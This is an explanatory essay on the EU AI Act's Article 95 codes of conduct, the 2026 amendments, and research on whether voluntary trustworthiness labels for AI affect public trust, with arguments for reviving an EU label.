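Article 69 of the 2021 proposal covered codes of conduct and became Article 95 of the final AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Article 95 requires the member states and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps supervise AI under the Act, to encourage companies to write such codes.

According to *Article 95* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a code can commit companies to applying some or all of the high-risk requirements to their non-high-risk AI. Codes can also address other matters, such as energy use, diverse development teams and accessibility for people with disabilities, for any AI system, high-risk or not. On these other matters, codes should set clear objectives and indicators to measure whether companies achieve them. The law doesn't require indicators when a code applies the high-risk requirements, such as accuracy.

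The impact assessment mainly envisaged codes written by industry associations. Article 95 also lets individual companies, including deployers, write them. The company that sells the hospital appointment system therefore doesn't have to wait for its association, and the hospital could write a code too. This makes codes easier to start but less informative, since a company that follows its own code has chosen its own standard.

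Article 95 does not provide for a public register, an outside check or a logo. It does mention "related governance mechanisms", so companies that share a code could hire auditors and design a seal, but this would be a private label rather than an EU one.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose amendments to the AI Act have applied since 27 July 2026, made only a small change to Article 95. When the AI Office and the member states encourage codes, they must now consider the needs of "small mid-caps" as well as those of smaller companies. Small mid-caps are companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise.

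The amendment did not change the deadline for reviewing the codes. The European Commission must evaluate their impact and effectiveness by 2 August 2028 and every three years after that, according to *Article 112*, a page of its online guide to the AI Act. The article requires the Commission to report to the Parliament and the Council on several other reviews, but requires only an evaluation of the codes.

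### Has anyone joined one?

There is little public evidence of the codes so far. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a Portuguese government overview of the AI Act's supporting instruments from about June 2026, explains what a code under Article 95 may cover but names none. A general web search also finds none. Some may exist, because a company can adopt a code without telling any authority. Article 95 has applied only since 2 August 2026, though companies could have written codes before then.

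The overview does give publication dates for two codes of practice. Despite their name, these differ from the codes of conduct because they help companies comply with legal duties, one for general-purpose AI models and the other for marking AI-generated content. The marking code also covers labels, but those in the European Commission's guidance show people that AI made or altered an image or text and are not a sign of quality.

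About 190 organisations had signed the marking code by the end of July 2026, some seven weeks after its publication. According to the European Commission, about half were small and recent companies. The signatories had a reason to sign, since the marking duties were about to begin. In *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the Commission promises them that enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code, so they can more easily predict what the authorities will expect.

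A company that follows an Article 95 code gets no such benefit, because it has no corresponding duty. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave raised this problem before the AI Act became law, when he asked in a talk whether the Act's treatment of "low-risk" systems was "a case of no sticks, no carrots" (University of Oslo, talk announcement, *Regulation of "low-risk" AI systems under the forthcoming AI Act*, 2024).

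The label would have offered companies an incentive, a mark that customers could see, but it is uncertain whether that would have been enough. Many small companies signed the marking code. However, signing a code is a smaller step than submitting a product to checks, and the signatories would have faced most of the obligations anyway.

### What an audited label looks like

The Swiss Digital Trust Label gives some idea of how the checks might have worked. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, developed it for digital services in general, including those that use AI. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. A company volunteers for an audit, and outside auditors test its service against 35 criteria. A committee of auditing experts then checks their report. If the service falls short, the company has to fix the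 problems before it can get the label. The label is valid for three years, with two audits in that time.

This design settles several points that section 5.G of the White Paper left open, such as who checks products and how long the label lasts. It also relies on private auditors, so national authorities would not have to examine every product. But an EU scheme of this kind would have needed far more auditors, and qualified ones were scarce.

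Of the 35 criteria, 12 concern security, nine reliability, eight data protection and six the fair treatment of users. Scharowski and colleagues' examples include encrypting data and keeping the service running, but none concerns the accuracy of an AI system's predictions. A hospital could learn from this label that a company protects patients' data, but perhaps not how accurate its software is.

Other private labels address different issues. GEEIS-AI, from the organisation Arborus, is a label for inclusive AI. Before launching it, Arborus published a charter whose signatories included Orange, Danone, EDF and L'Oréal. Euractiv's *Europe wants to frame AI* reports that the signatories committed to promoting gender diversity in AI teams, making developers aware of stereotypes and ensuring data quality.

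Both labels may be useful, but a buyer can't use them to compare products, because a service with strong encryption and a service from a diverse team have passed different tests. Codes of conduct have the same problem. An EU label with one set of requirements would have avoided it.

### Do labels make people trust AI?

Scharowski and colleagues tested how the Swiss label affects people's attitudes to AI. They interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302, a sample chosen to match the census. Participants considered three low-stakes uses of AI (recommending music, planning a route and comparing prices) and three high-stakes uses (diagnosing an illness, approving a loan and hiring staff). The label significantly increased people's trust and their willingness to use AI for both kinds of use, but it had a greater effect when the stakes were high.

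This is a problem for the White Paper's proposal, because people cared less about a label for uses it would have covered, such as music recommendations, than for recruitment software, which it would have excluded. Scharowski and colleagues suggested using labels for high-stakes AI too, to show the public that a system meets its mandatory requirements, which is the purpose of the CE marking in EU law.

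The interviews offer more support for the label. Interviewees strongly preferred independent audits, which the codes of conduct don't require. They also thought a label could ease their worries about privacy and data protection, but less so their worries about how well the AI works. They found it hard to tell what a word such as "fairness" meant on a label.

A more recent experiment, *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), tested a label with three levels on 100 people in Germany and Austria. Participants saw pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label, with green for high trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and red for low, and others had no label. Before the test, participants read that the colours reflected how well a product met the Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy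 AI, from the 2019 ethics guidelines.

When the label showed a higher level, people trusted products more, were more willing to accept and use them, and said they would pay more for them. A model that included the effect on trust fitted the data about 10<sup>231</sup> times better than one that left it out. This is overwhelming evidence that the label's level affected trust in this experiment, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

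The label did not improve people's opinion of the brand. This would make it less rewarding for companies, since a good result for one product might not help sell the others. People who knew more about AI tended to trust green products more and red products less than other participants did, so the label may have been least helpful to people who knew little about AI and most needed guidance.

Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow label, although they preferred products with a green label. This partly answers the fear that customers would regard a small company's unlabelled product as bad. But the Commission's scheme had no red label, so a careless company with a poor product could simply not apply, and customers might well assume that the product was average.

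Pfeuffer regards this as an advantage of labels with several levels over those that a product either has or lacks. The advantage depends on most products having a label. If only the makers of good products applied for a voluntary traffic-light label, every label would be green, and customers would again have to guess about products without one.

Not every experiment has found that labels have an effect. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, describes the evidence on labels as mixed and cites 2024 research in which AI certification labels made no difference. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) discusses a similar result from Wischnewski and colleagues. Their explanation was that a label works best for a moderately trustworthy system, because people who already trust a system don't need a label and one won't persuade people who deeply distrust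 it.

If that is right, the label would have done little for music recommendations that people already use without worrying. It might have helped more with an unfamiliar product whose quality people can't judge. This explanation would also fit the stronger effect that Scharowski and colleagues found for high-stakes uses, though they did not test it.

People may also overstate how much certification affects their choices. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* cites surveys in which about 71% of investors who had used a robo-advisor called certification or professional designations very important in choosing a financial adviser. The surveys did not test whether a certificate changed their choice.

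The participants were members of the public who imagined using a product, so the results may not apply to professional buyers, such as a hospital choosing software. Neither Scharowski and colleagues nor Pfeuffer tested how people react when a company says it follows a code of conduct, so their experiments can't show whether a label or a code builds more trust.

The design of Pfeuffer's experiment also illustrates the danger of false trust that BEUC and others had raised in the consultation. The products were invented and received their labels at random. A fridge with a green label was no better than one with a red label, but people trusted it more.

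### The case for bringing the label back

Stuurman and Lachaud (2022) made the first detailed case for restoring the label, a year after the Commission dropped it. In *Regulating AI. A label to complete the proposed Act on Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that the AI Act would leave many systems almost free of AI-specific rules, even though some could seriously affect fundamental rights. They proposed a voluntary label to give people more protection against medium- and low-risk AI.

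The 2026 amendment contains an example that supports their premise. In it, the European Union acknowledged that bias can also arise in AI outside the high-risk category, such as tools that assess applications for public permits or licences. Bias in such a tool can restrict people's rights or keep them from using public services. Under a new Article 4a, the tool's provider may use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary to find and correct such bias. The provider doesn't have to look for bias, but a label that required a bias test would have given it a reason to do so.

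The amendment may also take more AI out of the high-risk category and its mandatory rules, which would leave more to voluntary measures. AI in a product can count as high-risk if it is a safety component. The EU was concerned that the original definition of a safety component was too broad, so it clarified that AI does not have a safety function if it only makes a product more convenient or efficient.

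Yet the permit example also shows the limits of a label. The authority chooses the software, but the applicant bears the consequences of a biased decision and can't choose another authority that uses labelled software. If the danger is serious, a mandatory rule protects the applicant better. The European Commission has to consider every year whether to change the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. A label is better suited to products like the appointment system, where the hospital can choose between products and has to deal with the delays if it chooses badly.

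The best candidates for a label may be systems that only just escape the high-risk category. The AI Act lists sensitive areas of use, such as recruitment, but exempts systems in these areas from the high-risk rules if they pose no significant risk. The provider has to document why its system qualifies for the exemption and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The EU simplified the database entry in 2026 but kept these duties. An authority that awarded labels could have started from these documents, which would have reduced the extra paperwork for the provider.

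The objection about small companies has also weakened. It was strongest against a label that required a full quality management system. The AI Act originally let only microenterprises, the smallest companies, use a simplified version for high-risk AI, but the EU has since extended this to all small and medium-sized companies. If the simplified version is good enough for high-risk AI, it should be good enough for a voluntary label on an appointment system.

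A label with several levels, as Pfeuffer proposes, would give buyers more information than the Commission's single mark. But someone would have to decide what separates a green product from a yellow one, and Pfeuffer does not think objective criteria for this exist yet. The Commission had raised a similar difficulty when it argued that standards for a label would take too long.

### What the late standards mean for the label

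The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the AI Act, such as recruitment, and a year later to AI in products such as medical devices. The 2026 amendment postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The EU said it postponed them because the standards companies need to comply were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements.

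The standards for high-risk AI were late, which supports the Commission's argument. Standards for other AI systems, which are much more varied, would probably not have been ready sooner, and writing them might have taken experts away from the high-risk standards. The label would also have depended on national authorities, which were late too.

But a delay matters less for a voluntary label than for a mandatory rule. The European Union postponed the high-risk requirements because companies would have had to meet them without the standards and at a much higher cost. A late label would not have caused any company to break the law. A label could also reuse some of the high-risk standards once they exist. The delays are therefore a better reason to postpone a label than to abandon it.

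Codes of conduct can start without the standards, because Article 95 refers to the technical solutions and industry practices that are already available. This gives them an advantage over the label, though one that few companies seem to have used.

The postponement also means that when the review of the codes is due in August 2028, the high-risk requirements will have applied to the listed uses for only eight months, and to AI in products for no time at all. Companies will have had little chance to learn what the requirements cost or which of them make sense for simpler systems. If the Commission finds few codes, it will struggle to tell whether companies have rejected the idea or are still waiting to see how the mandatory rules work.
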